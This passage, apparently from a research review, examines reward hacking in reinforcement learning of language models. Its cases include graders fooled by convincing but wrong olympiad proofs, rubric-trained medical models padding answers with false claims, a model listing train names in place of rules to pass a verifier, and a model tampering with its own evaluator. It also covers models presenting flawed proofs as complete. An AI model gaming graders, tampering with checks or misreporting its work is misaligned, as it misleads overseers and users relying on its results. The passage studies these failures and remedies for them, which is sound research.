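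The other two published examples have similar gaps. In a tiling problem whose figure was missing, the model chose the tile that gave an answer that looked typical of a competition. In a problem about a two-player game, it counted how many points one player could block but didn't show that this was enough to stop every route the other player might take.

### Mistakes by the second judge

The new judge gave the coin proof 0.05 and the unlucky-number proof 0.1. Both low marks are reasonable, but the judge's mathematics was wrong in both cases. It tried to refute the claim about odd squares with the equation 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but the right-hand side is 24/3, or 8. The number 9 is unlucky because it is the square of an odd prime.

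For the coin problem, the judge gave "no" as the correct answer. Its argument was that a weighted sum of the coins never changes its remainder on division by 2011, because 2⁵ leaves the same remainder as −1. But 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a different remainder from −1. The sum isn't constant either, since moving a coin from the first box to the second raises it by 3. Zantema's construction shows that the correct answer is yes.

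Chen and colleagues call the grader an "independent expert judge", but it was apparently a language model, since they say they prompted it with the problem, a reference solution and the rubric. They repeat both false claims in their own commentary. A refutation with a specific counterexample or a modular invariant looks like expert work, and here it seems to have convinced readers who had good reason to check it.

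These mistakes weaken the check of 30 proofs but don't reverse its result. In both cases the judge correctly found the argument incomplete but gave the wrong reason. A judge that makes up a reason to reject a proof may also reject sound proofs, so it isn't safe to treat its 17%, 50% and 33% as measurements of correctness. They do show that two graders with the same rubric disagreed sharply about the proofs that one of them scored highest.

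### The redesigned grader

For the next series, M3, MiniMax put four layers between the proof and the reward.

1. Fixed rules give zero to obviously abnormal outputs, such as excessively long solutions.
2. A language model rewrites the remaining proofs in a common format, so that the graders can't reward a favourite opening or layout.
3. Three differently configured graders score the rewritten proof. They use more than one underlying model. Some work from a marking scheme, while others have to look for errors without one.
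4. The lowest of the scores becomes the reward.

MiniMax also discards a problem's whole group of responses when their scores are nearly equal, because such small differences are likely to be noise. This matters more for continuous scores than for pass-or-fail ones.

Rewriting is also risky because a model that tidies a proof might fill in a missing step. MiniMax describes a related problem in which graders complete an argument in their own analysis and then give the writer credit for it. For checking proofs at test time, the company instructs the grader to separate what the proof contains from what the grader has inferred. It says this brought some of the largest gains in practice.

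### Why use the lowest score?

MiniMax's main conclusion from the M2 run is that a training grader should accept as few wrong proofs as possible, even if that lowers its average accuracy. To see how these two aims can conflict, suppose three graders each accept 90% of sound proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. Requiring all three to accept a proof is the pass-or-fail version of taking the lowest score, while requiring two of the three is closer to taking an average.

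| | One grader | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs accepted | 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy if half the proofs are sound | 85% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| Wrong share of accepted proofs if half are sound | 18% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Wrong share of accepted proofs if a tenth are sound | 67% | 49% | 9.0% |

The two-of-three rule looks best on an ordinary test with equal numbers of sound and wrong proofs. But when the problems are hard and only a tenth of the attempts are sound, half of the proofs it rewards are wrong, compared with 9% under the stricter rule.

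When scores are continuous, averaging them can also reinforce a bluff more than a sound proof. For example, a sound but terse proof might score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, while a bluff scores 1, 1 and 0.4 because one grader noticed the gap. The bluff has the higher average, 0.8 against 0.77, but the sound proof has the higher minimum, 0.7 against 0.4. Averaging also lets a policy raise its reward on other proofs by pleasing the two lenient graders even more, whereas the minimum rises only if the harshest grader gives a better score.

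The calculation depends on the graders making different mistakes. If 5% of wrong proofs contain a kind of error that none of the three can detect, taking the minimum of their grades can't bring the false-positive rate below 5%. Training can amplify these errors because they are repeatable.

The drawback of the strict rule is that it rejects 27% of sound proofs, as the first row shows. If these rejections are random, they mostly slow training. If the rule consistently rejects a certain style of sound proof, the policy will learn to avoid that style. Chen and colleagues report signs of this. On three fairly routine IMO problems, M3's solutions relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the underlying structure. The researchers think M3 had learned the most defensible way to argue under a grader that errs toward rejection. That is plausible, but the long case analyses could also come from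 the base model or from the search M3 used at test time.

MiniMax acknowledges that the four layers slow training noticeably. To avoid calling several outside models for every check, the company trained M3 itself to imitate the combined grader. M3 has to list a proof's errors before giving a verdict, and 70% of its reward depends on the list matching the one from training. This makes it harder to earn reward by guessing a verdict from a proof's appearance. Chen and colleagues say that the proof writer and the proof checker then use the same standard of correctness. That standard includes the original graders' mistakes, so an error they missed is likely to get past the checker too.

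### The olympiad results

M3 scored 27 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO problems and 26 on the 2026 USAMO with one attempt per problem. With a search procedure, also called MaxProof, it scored 35 and 36, above the human gold-medal thresholds. The procedure writes 32 proofs for each problem, checks each proof four times and keeps the lowest score. It then revises the most promising proofs for up to ten rounds, either by patching the errors found or by trying a new route. It can stop early once two proofs have top marks, and it chooses which proof to submit through pairwise comparisons.

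The rises from 27 to 35 and from 26 to 36 come from running the search on a finished model, not from the new training grader. Chen and colleagues do not compare the same model trained with the single rubric grader and with the four layers, or with any one layer removed. M3 also differs from M2 in other ways. A slower run may also collect fewer accepted errors by a given step only because it has learned less. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a different remedy, tracks the training reward alongside the quality measures to rule out this explanation.

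Even within the search, it is hard to separate the effect of sampling many proofs from the effect of revising them. Chen and colleagues say that sampling 32 proofs alone would have added far less than 10 points. But in their table, the best of the first 32 proofs for each USAMO problem already total 36 points, the same as the final score, although their notes say that one of the six problems reached full marks only later. Revision raised the best score on just one USAMO problem, from 2 points to 6, but a 2-point proof won the final comparison because of its style. On the IMO problems, revision helped much more, raising the total for the best proofs from 24 to 35. That 24 is lower than the one-attempt score of 27, which suggests that the two sets of marks aren't strictly comparable.

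Chen and colleagues say an expert review found every 7-point solution complete and correct, but the published solution to Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO contains a small error. The problem calls a line sunny if it isn't horizontal, vertical or parallel to x + y = 0. For the six points (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,1), the solution states that any three in a line lie on x + y = 4. That is false, because the first three lie on x = 1. The proof needs only the fact that no sunny line contains three of the points, which is true, so one sentence would fix it. This fault is much smaller than those in the M2 examples, and a human marker might not deduct anything for it.

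Nemotron provides stronger evidence about grader-based rewards because official human markers graded its proofs. Moshkov and colleagues used three versions of the model, one trained with rewards from a grader model. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Rewards from a grader model are therefore compatible with rigorous proofs, at least when the model trained on them is one part of a larger system.

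Nemotron's graders still gave too much credit on the problems it didn't solve. During the search, the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements, from two versions of the model, gave it the top score. The search grader estimated a total of about 32 points, and a separate jury of models later gave about the same total. Both scored the same two problems too highly. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot", an error that taking the lowest of several scores can't remove. The overestimate was only two points, but all of it was on the problems that were hardest for the system, where a developer would most want reliable marks.

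### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

Two other groups have studied the same weakness with more control than a commercial training run allows, though neither used mathematical proofs. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. In each field they ran training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then marked the answers with the same rubrics, but their marks did not affect the reward.

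Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of rubric criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three outside models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, the share also rose for larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak grader.

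On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other model kept improving. This direct comparison between graders, which the M3 results lack, supports MiniMax's view that the choice of grader matters. But each combination had only one run, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

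The two graders made about the same mix of mistakes, though the weak one made roughly seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without the required claim. Graders of proofs who fill in a missing step themselves are also giving credit for something implied but not stated.

Even with a better grader, problems remained because the rubrics were incomplete. In the medical run with the strong grader, the three outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less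 than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

A marking scheme for a proof can have the same imbalance if it awards points for reaching certain milestones without requiring every step to be valid. MiniMax therefore has good reason to include graders that look for errors without a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead finds and repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

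In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. They deliberately biased the grader by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as praise of itself or a particular format. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, and the two diverged in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting at points ranging from step 68 to step 478. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover.

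Four of the six affected models scored lower after training than before on a test of the skill they were being trained for. The other two improved slightly, but less than a model trained without the bonus. The policy generally adopted a feature sooner if the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it may help explain the M2 run. Numbered steps and a verification section are common in good proofs, so a policy would produce them more often while it was still improving, and training would then reinforce them because they earned marks on their own.

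Both groups also tried to detect the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks during training as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It stopped shrinking at about the time the outside models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs, without the separate scores, and asked it when the exploitation began. The best version of the agent gave an estimate within 16 steps of the actual start in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the other.

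These results are consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that no alarm based only on the training record can be reliable in general. The agent used outside knowledge, such as the fact that self-praise doesn't make an answer better, and the other signal was a correlation observed in particular runs. Planted words and formats are also easier to recognise than the step about odd squares, which looks the same whether or not the omitted calculation works.

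## How much of the fault lies in the reward?

A language model can write a convincing wrong proof even if it was never rewarded for one. It may have picked up the style of proofs in pretraining, when it learns to predict existing text. It may be unable to solve the problem but write something anyway. Or its scoring may give no credit for "I don't know", which makes any guess worth trying. Only the last of these causes comes from a reward, and it would apply even if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer.

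### Errors from pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining can produce false statements even if all the training text is true. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because one can count a statement as "judged valid" if the model gives it a high enough probability. For a model without prompts, they show that

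error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here m is the share of statements the model misclassifies in an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it considers likely and how often those statements occur. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model can't distinguish valid statements from errors, m is about one half and nearly everything it writes is wrong.

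Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) made an earlier version of this argument.

Unlike birthdays, the validity of proofs follows rules that a model can learn, so errors in proofs are closer to those of a model too weak to represent the relevant distinction. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It continues "She lost it and was completely out of" using only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Across that sentence and the same one about a man, it must be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, a model that doesn't represent whether two groups overlap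 when n = 1 would continue the faulty induction about powers of ten as readily as a sound one.

Pretraining can therefore explain why text is fluent but wrong, though not why two training runs that start from the same pretrained model differ. The errors also don't have to persist. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else never makes a false statement. They also reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards, so later training made the model's confidence less reliable.

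### Errors from lack of ability

Some errors disappear when the model improves. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted reliably.

Inability explains why a model has no correct proof, but not why it presents a wrong one as finished. A model could instead write that it has no proof, but models did so in almost none of the failed attempts that Petrov and colleagues collected on the 2025 USAMO.

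A lack of ability also makes a faulty verifier more harmful. If the policy never produces a sound proof of some statement, every reward it earns on that problem is for a flawed proof that the verifier accepted. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in experiments where the model could tamper with its own evaluator. The model learned to tamper most readily when it had few chances to earn the reward honestly.

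### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that maximises its score never abstains. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

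They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, a guess is then worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A guess with a 10% chance of being right now costs 2.6 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2.

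Benchmarks measure finished models, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two scoring rules to compare them. But RLVR checks answers against a key using the same rule as most of the benchmarks, so the incentive enters training directly. An honest "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so GRPO never favours admitting failure.

With proofs, the incentive to bluff also depends on the grader's mistakes, because the policy earns reward whenever the grader accepts a proof, even a wrong one. If an accepted proof earns 1 point and a rejected one loses 3, a worthless proof that the grader accepts 90% of the time still earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. The deduction discourages bluffing only if the grader catches more than a quarter of the bluffs.

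### Improvement from random rewards

When a model changes during reinforcement learning, the reward may not be the cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500.

| A response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
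|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a random draw favours it, with probability 1/2 | 21.4 |
| it puts any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, which would account for roughly half of the observed gain. Making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using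 Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

#### The clipping explanation

Random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, keeps them from cancelling. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of responses. In their set-up, clipping stops these updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved 20% from its value when the model wrote the batch.

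Clipping limits how far an update can lower the probability of any token, but it limits increases only for rare tokens, not common ones. The upper limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with probability 0.02 reaches that limit at 0.024, but a token with probability 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. Over many updates, the policy therefore drifts towards the outputs it already produces most often.

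That drift helps only if the model's usual habit is a good one. The Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code, so random rewards had no coding habit to strengthen and either did little for them or made them worse. A further-trained version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses, but was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. When they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. They also calculate that the ordinary updates are at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But the ordinary updates point in random directions, so a correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed the same way would match their combined effect after about 300 updates.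 The runs without clipping are better evidence than this ratio, although Shao and colleagues found such runs erratic, with some improving by chance.

Peter Chen and colleagues think the model's initial strength matters more. If n of G responses are right, random rewards reduce the push towards right answers by an average of n(G − n)/G compared with correct rewards. This loss is 4 when 8 of 16 responses are right and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right, so the formula alone can't explain why strong models improve.

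#### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Some of the gain may not reflect better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 models had seen the test problems in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from flawed rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models were trained.

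The starting score was also low. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same research group reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without any training.

But memorisation isn't the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic. On puzzles about newly defined operations, which neither model appeared to have seen before, random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Both models could already solve most of these puzzles if given several attempts. Correct rewards did best in every setting. On BBH, a collection of harder reasoning tasks, they raised Qwen's score from 45.2%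 to 62.7%, while random rewards lowered it to 32.7%.

#### Habits that training amplifies

Researchers still dispute the mechanism, but the experiments all show that training can amplify a habit that the reward doesn't favour. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues describe large gains from "random rewards that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". By the same process, a pretrained model that usually glosses over the hard step of a proof might do so more often after training, even if the verifier never rewarded the omission.

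The effect of a reward also depends on what tends to accompany the rewarded behaviour. Shao and colleagues rewarded any response that contained the word "python", and the Qwen2.5-Math models improved. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded the same word in decimal addition, accuracy fell almost to zero.

A study of accepted errors therefore needs a control run with a different reward. MiniMax's run with a single grader had no such control, so drift may account for part of the change in the length and layout of its proofs. Such a study also needs more than one family of models. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model.

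### Changing only the verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* has the most complete set of controls. Besides the verifier that led the model to pad its explanations of policy decisions, the researchers tried several others. Each main run started from the same model, and only the verifier changed. The model's true score at the start was 0.731 out of 1. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

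| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 3.9, 3.8 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 3.3, 4.5 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 4.2 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 3.8 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 | 4.5 |
| Checks the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 | 4.6 |
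| Checks that the relevant features are there | 0.692 | 7.4 |
| Checks that the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 7.5, 8.6 |

The same reinforcement learning procedure produced better explanations with an exact verifier, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the decline. The model padded its explanations with irrelevant features only under the two verifiers that ignored such features. This match between what the verifiers overlooked and what the model learned is stronger evidence of a faulty reward than a low score, which can have several causes.

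A verifier that misread at random 30% of the time lowered the true score about as much as the verifiers that led to padding. But a developer would have noticed the random errors, because the noisy verifier was giving an average score of only about 0.46 late in training, while the sufficiency check was giving scores close to its maximum.

The verifier that checked only the decision resembles a check of final answers. The model nearly always got the decision right, so the responses in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. In this run, the outcome reward didn't improve the model's explanations or clearly damage them. They ended slightly worse than they began, but by less than the measurement uncertainty.

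The size of the harm is much less certain than its direction. In the original runs, the sufficiency check lowered the score by 0.218 points compared with exact rewards. In the ten further runs, which used different software, the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the model's weights and the number of trainable parameters, and none accounted for it. Giving one model more preliminary training, so that it started at 0.764 instead of 0.672, increased the drop from 0.017 to 0.087. A more capable policy was therefore better at exploiting the flaw, so lack of ability wouldn't explain the harm.

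### Lists in place of rules

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a task closer to mathematical reasoning. The model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must state a logical rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. The verifier also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name, which gives the right directions without explaining what distinguishes the two groups.

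To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and test the same output again. Renaming breaks a list of the old names but not a real rule. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the simple check but fails after the renaming.

They gave 1,000 tasks to models with and without RLVR. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they classify as trained without RLVR, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 produced 4, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning setting 83, and GPT-5 nano 368. This is weak evidence about RLVR, for several reasons:

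- Helff and colleagues only presume how OpenAI trained its models.
- Two OLMo-3 models that did have RLVR produced no shortcuts, contrary to the paper's statement that such models consistently do.
- GPT-5 mini produced none at its lowest reasoning setting, so the amount of reasoning matters as well as the training. GPT-4o wrote far less than GPT-5 mini did at its highest setting.

The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is more useful, because Helff and colleagues describe OLMo-3.1 as having the same set-up with longer RLVR. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 produced no shortcuts and OLMo-3.1 produced 13. Thirteen is a small number, but the difference suggests that shortcuts can appear as training continues.

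Their controlled experiment is much stronger. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps with the same settings. One copy received the simple verifier's reward, and the other had to pass the check with renamed objects. For the copy trained with the simple verifier, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10. For the copy trained with the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

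The verifier therefore caused the shortcuts in that experiment, although there was only one run of each kind. The policy stopped improving at the intended task but didn't get worse. Most of the shortcuts wouldn't fool a reader, since a list of trains plainly isn't a rule. However, one GPT-5 answer looked more like a rule, in effect defining a train as eastbound if it has this car, or that car, and so on, with every car named. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to hide the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 was asked for a rule, so it wrote the list as one.

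A flawed verifier doesn't always have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied ordinary faults in a Python benchmark's test suites rather than deliberately planted ones. It found that the faults inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20 points. Wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common over 800 training steps, probably because the faults were too specific to individual problems for the policy to learn a general way to exploit them.

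### A decisive experiment on proofs

To settle the question for mathematical proofs, researchers would need to start several runs from the same model, with the same problems, algorithm, length limits and number of updates, and change only the reward. Four kinds of reward would separate the main explanations:

- verdicts from a fallible grader model
- the same verdicts shuffled at random among the responses to each problem, to measure drift
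- verdicts as reliable as an expert's
- the fallible grader's verdicts, with some credit for admitting failure

Mathematicians who didn't know which run had produced each proof would then grade attempts at new problems, including some beyond the model's ability. They would record how many attempts were wrong, how many of those included an acknowledgement of the error, and how long it took to find each error. Repeating the runs with different families of models would guard against another result that holds only for Qwen.

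Each existing study has part of this design. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* and Helff and colleagues' controlled experiment change only the verifier and compare it with an exact or stricter check, but neither uses mathematical proofs. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak grader with a strong one in medicine and science. Mang and colleagues changed the reward in mathematics, but their problems had final answers and language models did much of the grading. MiniMax trained on proofs without a control, and the disputed experiments with human raters used reading and programming tasks.

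Marking the proofs would be expensive but possible. Suppose convincing wrong proofs make up 5% of attempts after training with one reward and 10% after training with another. Researchers would need about 430 independent proofs from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That makes about 1,700 for all four rewards, and more if they repeated any training run. Providing reliable rewards during training would be harder. With 512 responses per step, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, experts would have to mark 153,600 responses in a run of only 300 steps.

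## Can rewards for written reasoning be made to track validity?

Experts can't grade every proof in a training run, but they can grade enough to train a verifier that grades the rest. That verifier will make mistakes, and training may push the policy towards them. Researchers have tried to limit this by checking the verifier's reasons as well as its verdicts, by scoring smaller pieces of the reasoning, by showing the verifier an opponent's objections, and by auditing some of what it accepts.

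### Checking the verifier's criticisms

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and grades them itself. For training, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0.

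The verifier receives a problem and a proof, with no reference solution. It has to list any faults and then give a score. Its first reward was

R_format · R_score, with R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the mathematicians' score, s′ is the verifier's score, and R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has the same weakness as a check of final answers, because it depends only on the verdict, not the reasons for it. A verifier that scores a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. The judge that re-marked MiniMax's proofs made this kind of mistake. A policy that revised its proof in response to such criticism would be fixing the wrong thing.

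Zhihong Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to mark the first one's analyses. Mathematicians scored a sample of analyses according to whether the faults were real and justified the verdict, and the meta-verifier learned to reproduce those scores. Its score then became a factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta.

A correct score now earns little or nothing if the meta-verifier recognises that the reasons given for it are invented. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier's ratings had also been part of the training reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that suit its weaknesses.

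The meta-verifier's training has the same gap, since its reward also compares only scores. The researchers respond that checking a fault someone has named is easier than finding one, which is plausible for many faults. Finding the error in the induction about powers of ten takes some thought, but once a critic says that the two groups don't overlap when n = 1, a reader can confirm this by writing out two groups of one number each.

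### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

When the researchers asked the proof-writing model, or generator, to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could use the verifier's criticisms to improve a proof, so it understood them to some extent. Its overconfidence fits the incentives described earlier, because a model rewarded only for its proof gains nothing by admitting a fault.

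The new reward does pay for it. The generator writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z of that proof, in the same format as the verifier's analyses, ending with a score s′. The verifier gives the proof a score s, and the meta-verifier marks the analysis. The reward is

R = R_format(Y, Z) · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z),

R_Z = R_score(s′, s) · R_meta(Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, and R_score is again 1 − |s′ − s|. The table gives the rewards from the formula, assuming that the layout is right and that an analysis that agrees with the verifier gets full marks for quality.

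| Proof | Verifier's score | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | Calls it sound | 1 |
| Small gaps | 0.5 | Names the gaps, scores it 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Small gaps | 0.5 | Calls it sound | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | Names the flaw, scores it 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | Calls it sound | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, which the verifier misses | 1 | Names the flaw, scores it 0 | 0.76 |
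| Fatal flaw, which the verifier misses | 1 | Calls it sound | 1 |

Suppose the generator has only a fatally flawed proof, and the verifier accepts it with probability f. Calling the proof sound earns f on average. Admitting the flaw earns 0.76f + 0.24(1 − f), which is higher whenever f is below one half, that is, when the verifier catches the flaw more often than not. If the verifier usually misses the flaw, the generator earns more by calling the proof sound, because the reward for self-assessment depends on agreement with the verifier, even when the verifier is wrong.

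A stronger generator also writes errors that are harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. At first mathematicians supplied the labels with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the fault is real.
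3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. The procedure discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

Repeating the analysis helps catch flaws that the verifier detects only occasionally. If it detects a flaw 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is about 4%. But if the verifier can never detect a proof's flaw, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns from that label that the proof is correct. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

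#### How good the proofs were

For the hardest problems, the finished model ran a large search. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and four of the six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

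The generator typically identified real faults in its own proofs of the problems it didn't fully solve. Nemotron did worse at the 2026 IMO, where the graders gave too much credit on both unsolved problems. But the contests covered only 24 problems. The search proofs had also already passed heavy checking, so they don't show how reliably the generator reports faults in a single response.

The evidence for single responses comes from 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national contest, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every subject area. The model's own verifier marked the responses, which favours the model because its generator was trained to score well with a verifier of the same family. Zhihong Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the meta-verifier or one without the self-assessment reward, so their results show that the whole method works but not how much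 either part contributes.

### Scoring individual steps

Process rewards score each step of an argument separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a reward model on 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to competition problems. With the help of this reward model, a language model solved 78% of the problems in a representative subset of the MATH test set. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over a reward model trained on final answers at about 8%.

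The researchers used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, and counted a solution as successful if its final answer was right. So the result shows that judgements of steps help predict right answers, but leaves open whether a policy would keep writing valid steps if its reward came from such a model.

Later work tries to make the checks on parts of the reasoning harder to fool. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on logic problems that give some facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes one passage arguing that the statement is true, one arguing that it is false, and one arguing that the facts don't settle it. Lean checks the formal proofs in the first two. Each passage earns its own reward. The training algorithm applies the resulting advantage only to that passage's words, and adds a shared advantage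 for the final answer and layout.

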